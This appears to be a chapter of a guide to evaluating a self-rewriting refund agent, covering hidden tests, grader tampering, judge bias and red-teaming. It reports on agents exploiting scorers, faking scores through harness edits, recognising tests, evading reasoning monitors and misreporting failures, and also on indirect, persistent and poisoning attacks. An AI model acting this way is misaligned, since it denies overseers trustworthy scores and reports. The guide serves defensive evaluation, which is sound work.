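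Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong because deliberate tricks like the table were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Tests that combine features are also harder to pass, even for an honest programmer. Whatever the cause, the visible score didn't reliably show whether the program worked.

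Showing the agents more tests cut the gap on the database job from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler. The shop should therefore keep some combinations hidden, such as a late parcel containing a damaged coat bought partly with a voucher, even if the optimiser has practised on each of these elements separately.

### When the model recognises a test

A model that detects signs of a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh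 that lack of failures alongside the findings on test recognition.

Counting the runs in which a model writes "this may be a test" isn't enough to show how often it suspects one. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and notes that such reasoning may stop appearing legibly in the model's output as training continues.

The refund agent would have plenty of clues that it was being tested if every test customer had the same surname, no earlier orders and an address on Example Street. The shop can make its tests more realistic by using real complaints and replacing the personal details with plausible ones. It can also run the same complaints with and without an obvious clue and compare the decisions. If the agent refuses more doubtful claims when the order is marked "TEST", the holdout score overstates how well it handles real claims.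 If the decisions match, the agent may still have noticed some other clue. As a further check, the shop can compare holdout results with the agent's later decisions about real customers, since those cases aren't staged.

### Right once or right every time

A holdout score usually comes from one try per task, which can hide inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants, and asked each model every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer every question in a family correctly four times out of four, the five models' average fell to 85.8%.

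If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, its single-try score is c/6. Its chance of being right on four tries drawn from the six is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. With five correct answers out of six, the question's result is 5/15, or 33%. The family score multiplies the results for the four questions, so a family with one mistake in 24 answers scores 96% on single tries but 33% on consistency.

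This is a harsh measure, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. People got about 91% of these questions right on a single attempt. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers involved misreading an image, so an agent that reads only text would probably do better. On the text-only questions, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on consistency.

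The consistency measure separated models that looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them in only one of the four variants, so testing a single wording of each complaint would often have missed the fault.

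Cost-cutting can also make an agent less consistent. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 used little reasoning before it answered, its consistency score was 35.3%, compared with 67.6% at the highest reasoning setting. The chance of at least one correct answer per family stayed close to 100%. If the refund agent's optimiser saved money by cutting reasoning, a test that allowed several tries might show no harm.

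The shop could write three variants of each holdout complaint, changing the names, the amounts or the order of the facts, and run the original and each variant four times. For 200 complaints, that means 3,200 runs per candidate. The extra runs measure consistency, but they hardly reduce the margin of error for new kinds of complaint because the sample still contains only 200 independent cases.

Consistency matters more to the shop than to most users of a chatbot, because a dishonest customer can try again. If the agent accepts a false claim one time in twenty, and the attempts are independent, a customer who rewords the claim and sends it 14 times has a better than even chance of getting paid.

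## Graders: keeping the agent from influencing its own score

In a holdout test, a simple program can compare the agent's refund with the correct amount. It can't grade the accompanying reply, which may be rude or promise a replacement the shop doesn't have. The staff don't have time to read thousands of replies, so the shop would probably use a second language model to judge them.

The score can go wrong in three ways. The agent may edit the grader or the file that holds its scores, which the shop can prevent with write protection. The agent may learn what the grader rewards and supply that instead of good service, so the shop should keep the grading rubric and reference answers secret. The grader may also favour the agent's replies, perhaps because both run on the same model. A stronger judge from another developer may reduce that bias, but the shop needs people to score a sample of replies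 to measure how much remains.

### Edits to the grader and the record

An agent can falsify its score without editing the grading script. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of an otherwise harmless change in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The paper calls such edits "harness tampering" and classifies each one by where it occurs and which condition it breaks.

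An edit can occur where the system runs a version (execution), scores it (evaluation), chooses which versions to keep (selection), stores results (recording) or passes material to later rounds (propagation). The table lists the seven conditions, with invented examples from the shop.

| Condition | What must hold | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion | Count a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write back |
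| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened | Save every score as 100% |
| Procedural integrity | Calculations and decisions follow the set procedure | Retry failed complaints until they pass, and report one try |
| Authorisation and access | The agent stays within its permitted limits | Read the holdout answers |
| Protected files and state | Protected files keep their contents | Change the grading script |
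| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Credit the candidate with the incumbent's score |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | Leave out complaints on which the agent crashed |

Real changes aren't labeled for tampering, so Wang and colleagues planted their own examples in recorded changes from three self-improving systems. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in pairs. In each pair, one edit broke a condition, and the other did the job the first appeared to do, at the same place in the code, without breaking the condition. Eight language models then acted as auditors.

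When told which lines to check, the best auditor, Claude Opus 5, classified 90.4% of cases correctly. Finding the lines unaided was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash raised almost no false alarms but found only 24.8% of the tampered edits. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

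The researchers then used Luna to audit published runs from five systems. ADAS designs new agents in code, AFlow searches for better workflows, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents rewrite their own code. ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents edit their workspaces and shared settings, but it doesn't evolve its harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per round | Flagged edits still active in the final best agent, average |
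|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Records too incomplete to trace |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The definition of tampering ignores both intent and whether the edit helped the agent, so these rates don't measure the share of rounds in which an agent tried to cheat. For example, dropping failed runs from a log to shorten the file counts as tampering. This definition suits a safety case because a log without failures misleads the shop whatever the agent's reason. But in the Hyperagents experiments the official evaluator stayed fixed, so many of the flagged edits there may have changed only the agent's internal checks.

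Luna's errors could also make these counts too high or too low. It wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits, but the table counts rounds, and one round may contain many edits. If every finding were a false alarm, an average AFlow round would need about 3 harmless edits that looked as suspicious as the planted ones, and a Darwin Gödel Machine round would need about 19. False alarms could therefore explain much of the AFlow figure, but they less convincingly explain the three highest rates. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted edits, so it may have missed real ones too. It may do worse on real edits, because a model from the same family wrote the planted ones, and the two models may overlook the same kinds of tampering.

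In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits that Luna flagged in the first ten rounds were still active in the final best agent after runs of 80 to 100 rounds. If the refund agent's log started omitting crashes on the fifth night, comparing the versions from nights 89 and 90 would not reveal the fault, because both would have it. The shop should regularly compare the current files with the originals as well as with the previous night's.

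The type of tampering also varied by system. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents, execution for 42% in ADAS, and records for 30% in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The operator therefore has to write-protect the code that runs the tests and the code that stores the results, as well as the grading script.

The shop can also have a model audit each night's changes. The researchers chose Luna for its price, since searching all 1,801 test samples cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol. The shop has only one set of changes a night, so even Sol would cost about 14 cents a night if those changes were about the size of a test sample. An employee should still read whatever the auditor flags, because Sol named the correct broken condition for only 61% of the planted edits.

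### Four scorers that rewarded the wrong thing

The Infinity Machine's agents couldn't write to their scorers, but Ganesan still found four cases in which they exploited the scoring rules.

1. One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. The scorer counted parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Within two and a half minutes, the agents had reduced the count from five to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. A stricter counter restored the count to five.
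2. Another task was to find a larger quantum error-correcting code. The scorer gave partial credit for near misses, so a failed attempt at size 25 scored 0.813, while a valid code of size 24 scored 0.80. Ganesan then restricted partial credit to much closer misses.
3. In the search for planets, agents looked for brief dips in a star's light. The scorer accepted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can't lose more than 100% of its light. Ganesan added physical limits and other tests.
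4. After that repair, an agent worked out that the scorer capped the credit for common finds but not for dips that occurred only once. It submitted 240 of those, along with 39 supposed planets based on two dips each. Ganesan introduced more caps and required at least three dips for a planet.

Eight of the 39 runs that seemed to improve on their starting point owed some or all of the gain to scorer flaws that Ganesan later fixed. Scoring on hidden data didn't prevent this. When Ganesan regraded the catalogue from the third case under the repaired rules, its public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and its hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75.

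The refund agent could do the same with a rubric that gives one point each for an apology, an explanation and a next step. Its optimiser might add three stock sentences to every reply, including replies that refuse money the shop owes. The shop should tell the agent what good service means but prevent the nightly job from accessing the exact points and the reference answers. The judge's written comments also reveal the rubric, so the optimiser should see them only for development complaints. Ideally, a different judge with a different rubric would grade the holdout.

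Keeping the scoring rule secret slows the optimiser's learning but can't fix a bad rule, because the optimiser can still discover by trial and error what raises the score. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their notes or final message before Ganesan found it in the scores. Checking these takes little effort, although an agent might not write down the next exploit.

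### Testing the grader itself

A team can test a grader on cases with known answers. Ganesan's final planet scorer accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue and none of 80 random fake claims. Both results are needed because a scorer that rejected everything would also accept no fakes.

Ganesan's system can also have an agent attack the scorer. In its autonomous mode, one agent picks a problem and writes the program that checks solutions, and another tries to construct invalid solutions that the program will accept. The kernel replays each attempt, and the final checking programs rejected all the attempts across three runs. The shop could collect bad replies that its judge once wrongly rated as good and replay them whenever it changes the judge or the rubric.

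In one autonomous run, worse solutions received higher scores. The task was to sort 31 numbers with a fixed sequence of comparisons, using fewer than the record of 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

None of the checks revealed the mistake. The kernel confirmed that the program counted comparisons correctly in eight test cases. The auditing agent tried 23 exploits but assumed that the range ran in the intended direction. A third agent, which never saw the checking program, wrote its own and confirmed that the final solution was valid. The agent that wrote the report mentioned that two documents gave different scores for the record but didn't find out why.

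The mistake didn't affect the result, because no agent found a valid solution with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have left it out, because the report covers only the highest-scoring solution. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task and now recommends checking that better test cases get higher scores. At the shop, this could be as simple as confirming that a correct reply scores higher than a wrong one.

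An agent can also mistake a fault in the test for a result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

### When models grade models

Models often favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this preference in eight models from four developers. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias for each answer was:

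bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's bias is two places. A model doesn't count as biased for ranking its own excellent answers highly if the other judges do too. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but its bias was only about one place because the other judges also liked its answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

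Telling judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, and removing the rubric made almost no difference. Judges favoured answers from their own developer's two models by 1.27 places, so a sibling of the agent's model may be no more independent than the model itself. But that figure includes each judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates bias towards a sibling model from bias towards a judge's own answers by never letting judges score their own outputs. Doctors had not yet finished grading the answers in the study by Ansari and colleagues, so it shows that judges disagree in their own favour but not which of them is right.

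Some studies find only a weak preference or none. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Without author labels, the preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family. Judges may be responding mainly to a familiar writing style, which would explain why the preference disappeared when there was no writing to judge.

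A judge may also pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends checking how often the judge makes the same mistake with an equally poor answer from another model, since only errors above that rate count as self-preference.

Style can affect scores too. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Longer answers may be more complete, but Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers scored highly even when paired with unrelated questions. An optimiser could exploit this by filling the shop's replies with long apologies. To test the judge for this bias, an employee could double the length of 50 replies without adding information and check whether their scores rise.

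A more capable grader should catch more factual mistakes, but it isn't necessarily fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so.

Using another developer's model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If the shop's agent and judge are both highly accurate, they may share some of their remaining errors.

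### Measuring the judge against people

Before relying on a judge, the shop should have its staff score a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which version wrote each reply. The table shows a hypothetical result for 100 replies from each version.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the staff call good | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Good replies the judge passes | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
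| Bad replies the judge passes | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Total the judge passes | 80 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

The judge's verdicts match the staff's on 178 of the 200 replies, or 89%, but a judge that passed everything would have matched on 160. This judge passes 14 of the 40 bad replies, and most of those 14 come from the candidate. As a result, its scores show a six-point gain where the staff's show none. The candidate may have learned to write bad replies that the judge passes.

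With only 20 bad replies from each version, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The staff should read more replies before the shop blames the judge or rejects the candidate. Two employees should also score some of the same replies separately. If they agree only 85% of the time, the shop needs a clearer rubric before it can say much about the judge.

### Sampling and replay

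Scoring 200 replies at two minutes each takes almost seven hours, which a small shop can't afford for every nightly candidate. It can save time by using a program for whatever has an exact answer, such as amounts and order numbers, and people only for part of the rest:

1. The evaluation service saves each complaint, reply and grade, along with the rubric and the judge's model version, where the agent can't change them.
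2. A second judge from another developer grades the same replies.
3. The staff decide the cases on which the two judges disagree.
4. The staff also read a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

Suppose the shop grades 1,000 replies a month and the judges disagree on 80. The staff read those and a random 100 of the other 920, which takes six hours a month. If they find 3 wrong grades among the 100, the best estimate is about 28 among the 920, though the true number could be from fewer than 10 to nearly 80. The staff can't base this estimate on the disputed cases instead, because those are probably harder than average.

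The random sample can catch errors that both judges make, which the shop would miss if it saved money by reading only the disputed cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap, specialised grading models and language models tended to be wrong in the same places, so passing cases from the cheap judge to the expensive one gained little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses contradictions in models' answers to detect shared errors, but notes that models can also share an error consistently, without contradictions. For example, if both judges apply the mistaken rule that customers must always pay return postage, they will both pass a reply that wrongly charges a customer for returning a broken mug.

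The saved cases also help when a supplier updates the judge. If the agent's score rises by five points that week, the shop can have the new judge regrade last month's replies. If those replies also score about five points higher than before, the judge has probably become more lenient and the agent may not have improved.

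## Red teaming: what attackers can make the agent do

Most of the complaints in the shop's holdout set come from honest customers. To find out how the agent handles dishonest ones, the shop needs a red team that writes the emails a scammer would write, sends them to a copy of the agent, and records what it does.

### Five kinds of attack

Tangle asks for tests of at least five kinds of attack, and a real scam may combine several:

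- Prompt injection: the hostile instructions may be direct, from the person talking to the agent, or indirect, in material the agent looks up, such as a product review.
- Data theft: the agent sends the shop's data, such as its supplier prices, to an outsider.
- Permission escalation: the agent gains access that its job doesn't require, perhaps because the nightly job writes a tool that opens more of the order database.
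- Exposure of personal data: the agent tells one customer another's address. The attacker may only have to claim to be a relative.
- Policy override: the attacker persuades the agent that a rule, such as the time limit on returns, doesn't apply.

Indirect injections have been more dangerous to agents than direct attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in spring 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

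The shop's testers should check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which attackers usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it in its final reply. The attackers managed both 8,648 times.

### Attacks that the agent saves

The refund agent learns from each day's conversations, so a scammer's story that works on Monday may be in a skill file by Tuesday and affect every later customer.

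Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*, tested this kind of delayed attack on seven widely used harnesses. Most of their 328 cases follow these steps:

1. Text that an attacker controls reaches the agent.
2. The harness saves something from it in a memory, skill, tool or other lasting file.
3. In a later session, a user makes a harmless request, and the agent loads the saved material.
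4. A program checks whether the agent then did something it had no authority to do.

The attack success rate ranged from 1.3% for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.3% for the same harness running MiniMax M2.5. The harness mattered too, with attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding 4.0% of the time in Codex CLI and 16.9% in Claude Code. The shop therefore can't tell from a supplier's test of its model how safe that model will be in the shop's own harness. Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped attacks earliest overall but did worst on attacks through skill files, which the refund agent rewrites every night. Zhang and colleagues used each harness's most permissive settings, so a company with enforced limits should do better.

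The researchers also removed one step at a time from 279 of the attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The full attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. The rate fell to 2.5% when nothing hostile was left in storage between sessions, and to 1.8% when they cleaned the stored material before the later request. The shop can therefore stop many such attacks by cleaning files between the nightly job and the next morning, if it can tell which ones to clean.

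The agent shouldn't be responsible for cleaning up after an attack. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 cases and found that agents often recognised a risk but didn't refuse the action or fully repair the damage. The most vulnerable phase in all three harnesses was configuration, when someone sets up or changes the harness. Gong and colleagues add that deleting the original source of contamination may leave its effects in files that later versions derived from it, which is a good reason to revoke a contaminated version's descendants as well.

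### Poisoned practice tasks

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) attacked three self-modifying coding agents through the practice tasks they learn from. Each task asked for a program that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate to help confirm that it has reached the real site. The test servers all had untrusted certificates, so only a program that skipped the check could pass.

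Within five rounds, two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, had written themselves instructions to skip the certificate check. Roesner and Kohno then gave them ten ordinary tasks, three times each, involving sites with valid certificates. All 30 resulting programs skipped the check in each of the five poisoned runs, while none did in the four comparison runs, where the practice servers had valid certificates.

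The attack didn't always work. The third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a prompt that asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. The attack succeeded only after the researchers changed that prompt, and then with only one of three models. An attempt to plant a hidden backdoor mostly failed. Every practice task was poisoned, so the experiments don't show whether a few bad tasks among hundreds would be enough.

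Once the agents had learned the bad habit, however, it was hard to remove. The researchers trained one poisoned version of each agent further, then repeated the ordinary tasks:

| Further practice | Insecure programs, Darwin Gödel Machine (modified prompt) | Insecure programs, SICA | Insecure programs, Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of task, with valid certificates | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
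| A general security benchmark, with one certificate task added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this exact fault | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Only practice aimed at the exact fault helped much, and a company can't design that practice until it has discovered the fault. Even after such practice, SICA kept a milder version of the bad instruction. Restoring a version from before the poisoning seems safer than trying to train the fault away.

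Model reviewers didn't reliably catch the problem either. SICA sends each proposed change to three language-model reviewers. In the runs with Qwen3.5, all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed narrowing it, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was security. It approved the rule in the first round because strict checking would have failed the tests, and blocked a similar proposal in the second round.

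Something similar could happen at the shop by accident. Suppose many practice complaints come from a marketplace whose orders the agent can't look up, and the only way to score well on them is to pay without checking. The agent might learn to skip the order lookup for everyone. Tests on honest customers would show nothing wrong, because their orders are real.

The shop can test for this over two days in an isolated copy of the whole system. On the first day, testers send hostile complaints, and that night the copy rewrites itself as usual. On the second day, other test customers send ordinary complaints and a few false claims. The shop compares this copy's decisions with those of a second copy that never received the hostile complaints.

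The test should also record how far each attack got. In the HarnessSafe tests, attacks on two harnesses succeeded 10.1% and 10.8% of the time, but one harness more often stopped attacks soon after the agent read the hostile text. The other more often stopped them only after the text had influenced the agent's work or the agent had tried the unsafe action. If a hostile sentence reaches the skill files, that needs fixing even if the sentence hasn't changed a decision yet, because the agent might act on it in the next rewrite.

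### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

The easiest red-team test is to replay a list of published attacks. This shows whether an old weakness has returned, but it is poor evidence of whether the agent would resist new attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Its automated attackers repeatedly proposed hostile text, scored the result and kept what worked. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two prompt-based defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed list of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

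The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. This comparison favours the participants, since there were hundreds of them and only one program, but it suggests that the shop shouldn't rely on automated attacks alone.

Newer models mostly resist fixed lists of attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested whether two models would give forbidden help with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after each refusal. The attacks came from users seeking harmful content, not from injections against an agent, but adapting gives attackers the same advantage in both cases.

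If the shop keeps a list of attacks, it should collect ones that worked on a strong model. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. In a sample of attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, none worked on Opus 4.5.

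### Attack success rates in 2026

Published attack success rates have fallen quickly for some models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time in an August update. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra withstood all but 0.21% of such attacks. However, OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers similar to those in this test, so a new attacker might do better. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

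The same model can have very different attack success rates in different tests. Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt against Claude Opus 4.5, including those by beginners. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for attacks that were already very strong. VentureBeat compares two uses of Claude Opus 4.6, writing code and operating a computer through its screen.

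| Source | Model and test | Success rate for one attempt | After more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, all attempts in a competition | 0.5% | Not given |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
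| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | 3.77% | Not given |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks | 0.21% | Not given |

With extra safeguards, the final attack success rate against Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen was still 57.1%. A shop that read only the coding result might have let its agent operate the payment website by mouse and keyboard, where attacks succeeded far more often.

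None of these figures predicts how often a real agent will fail. The attackers in the Dziemian competition could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages scammers usually lack. But they had only one turn, while a scammer can keep writing to the shop for weeks.

### How to read a clean result

Suppose the shop's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The highest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

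p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The shop can be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 1%. For any large number of attempts, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Whether an upper limit of 1% is acceptable depends on how many hostile messages arrive. The table compares a large service that receives 10,000 a day with a small shop that receives 20.

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Possible successes at the large service | Possible successes at the small shop |
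|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 a day | About 2 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day | One every 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day | One every 50 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day | One every 500 days |

The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But the large service would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to rule out more than one success a day, and this would hold only if the attempts were independent and resembled the real attacks.

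Red-team attacks are rarely independent of one another. A tester who words the same story about a lost parcel 300 ways is testing roughly one idea. Zhang and colleagues built their 328 cases from 79 designs and warn against treating them as statistically independent. The same problem appears in the figures for Opus 4.5. If each very strong attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded against about 99% of targets within 100 attempts, but they succeeded against only 63%. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones added little information about the easy ones.

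An adaptive attacker also changes the success rate. After 300 failures, a scammer uses what the replies revealed to write the next message, and can resend any message that works. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against several models rose faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and reused it. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes.

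If a scammer finds a message that works half the time and sends it from 100 addresses, the shop should expect about 50 wrong refunds, even if its first 300 tests were clean. If the nightly job saves the trick, the damage may continue after the scammer stops writing. The clean result therefore shows only that particular attackers, with a certain amount of effort, failed against one version of the agent. The payment service still has to limit the shop's losses.

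### What to record, and when to repeat the test

Without details of the attacker's effort, "passed red team" could mean that someone spent an afternoon trying an old list of attacks. A useful record would contain at least the entries in this table, which is filled in with an invented test of the refund agent.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, harness, prompts, skills, tools and permissions, with a fingerprint of the files |
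| Attacker's access | Testers could read the skill files and refund rules, but not the model's weights or internal scores |
| Effort | Two people for three days, and an automated attacker with 5,000 attempts |
| Attempts and successes | 40 distinct ideas across the five kinds of attack; two led to wrong refunds |
| Evidence of success | The test payment service received the wrong refunds |
| Persistence | One of the two tricks appeared in the next day's skill file |
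| Fixes | The shop revoked that version and stopped the nightly job from learning from disputed refunds |
| Retest | The original attacks and 50 new variants all failed |
| Gaps | Nobody tested photos or complaints in other languages |

The shop should confirm successful attacks with exact checks wherever it can. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool the models that judge whether an attack worked, so they verified their successful attacks by hand.

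The shop should hide some of the attacks from the nightly optimiser, as with the holdout complaints. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data, and the shop could similarly hide half its attacks.

The people who built the defences should try to break them first, because they know where the weak points are. The shop then needs testers who didn't build the agent, and it should tell them how the defences work. A small shop couldn't come close to the $171,800 prize fund of Gray Swan's 2025 competition, but it may be able to afford a few days of a specialist's time. It can also learn from public tests of its harness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated Gray Swan competitions and a three-week bug bounty that paid people for finding injections that work on production harnesses. But outsiders won't find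 a bad rule in the shop's own skill files unless the shop shares those files.

Human testers can't run a full test every night. Before each rewrite goes live, the shop can replay its past attacks, run a short adaptive attack, and check the new files for anything that came from a hostile complaint. The shop might run the two-day test weekly and hold back any change to how the agent learns until the agent passes.

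Red teams should test the agent again whenever it gets a new model, harness, tool, permission or source of data. They should also retest it when someone publishes a new kind of attack, and every few months regardless. A new version of the harness needs a full test even if the model stays the same, because GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as vulnerable in one harness as in another.

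## Comparison with the current version: deciding whether a change goes live

By morning, the shop may have a rewritten agent, its holdout results and its red-team record. It then has to decide whether this candidate should replace the version now answering customers, using a set of checks called the promotion gate. The shop should write these checks down before it sees any results. Otherwise, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a team can accept a regression in a release it favours and reject another release for the same regression.

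### Six conditions instead of a total score

A candidate goes live only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Gain: it handles more held-out complaints correctly than the incumbent, by more than luck would explain.
2. Safety: on each protected measure, such as refusing false claims, it is no worse than a fixed reference version by more than a stated tolerance.
3. Cost: it costs at most, say, 1.5 times as much per complaint as the incumbent.
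4. Red team: past attacks fail against it, and so does a short adaptive attack.
5. Side effects: during the tests, it contacts no new addresses, changes no unexpected files and takes no unapproved actions.
6. Rollback: a rehearsal of the switch back to the incumbent has worked.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar rule, under which a high task score can't make up for a failed mandatory check. *ExecCritic* (2026), a method for improving coding agents, also requires every check to pass. The release owner fixes the test cases, the smallest gain that counts, the retries, the time limits and the treatment of infrastructure errors before either version runs. The treatment of infrastructure errors is easy to overlook, but if the test payment service fails for ten minutes and the staff decide afterwards which runs to discard,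 they may discard mostly the candidate's failures.

Some companies do use a combined score. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service agent that handles refunds in production and learns from its own mistakes. A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version on the average of two percentages: the share of simulated cases it passes and the share of its test conversations free of confirmed faults. It can therefore pass two percentage points fewer of the simulated cases if the share of conversations with confirmed faults also falls by two points. Jiang and colleagues chose the average so that a larger gain on one measure could outweigh a small loss on the other. They also require a comparison on real customers and a person's approval, either of which might stop a candidate whose gain doesn't justify its loss.

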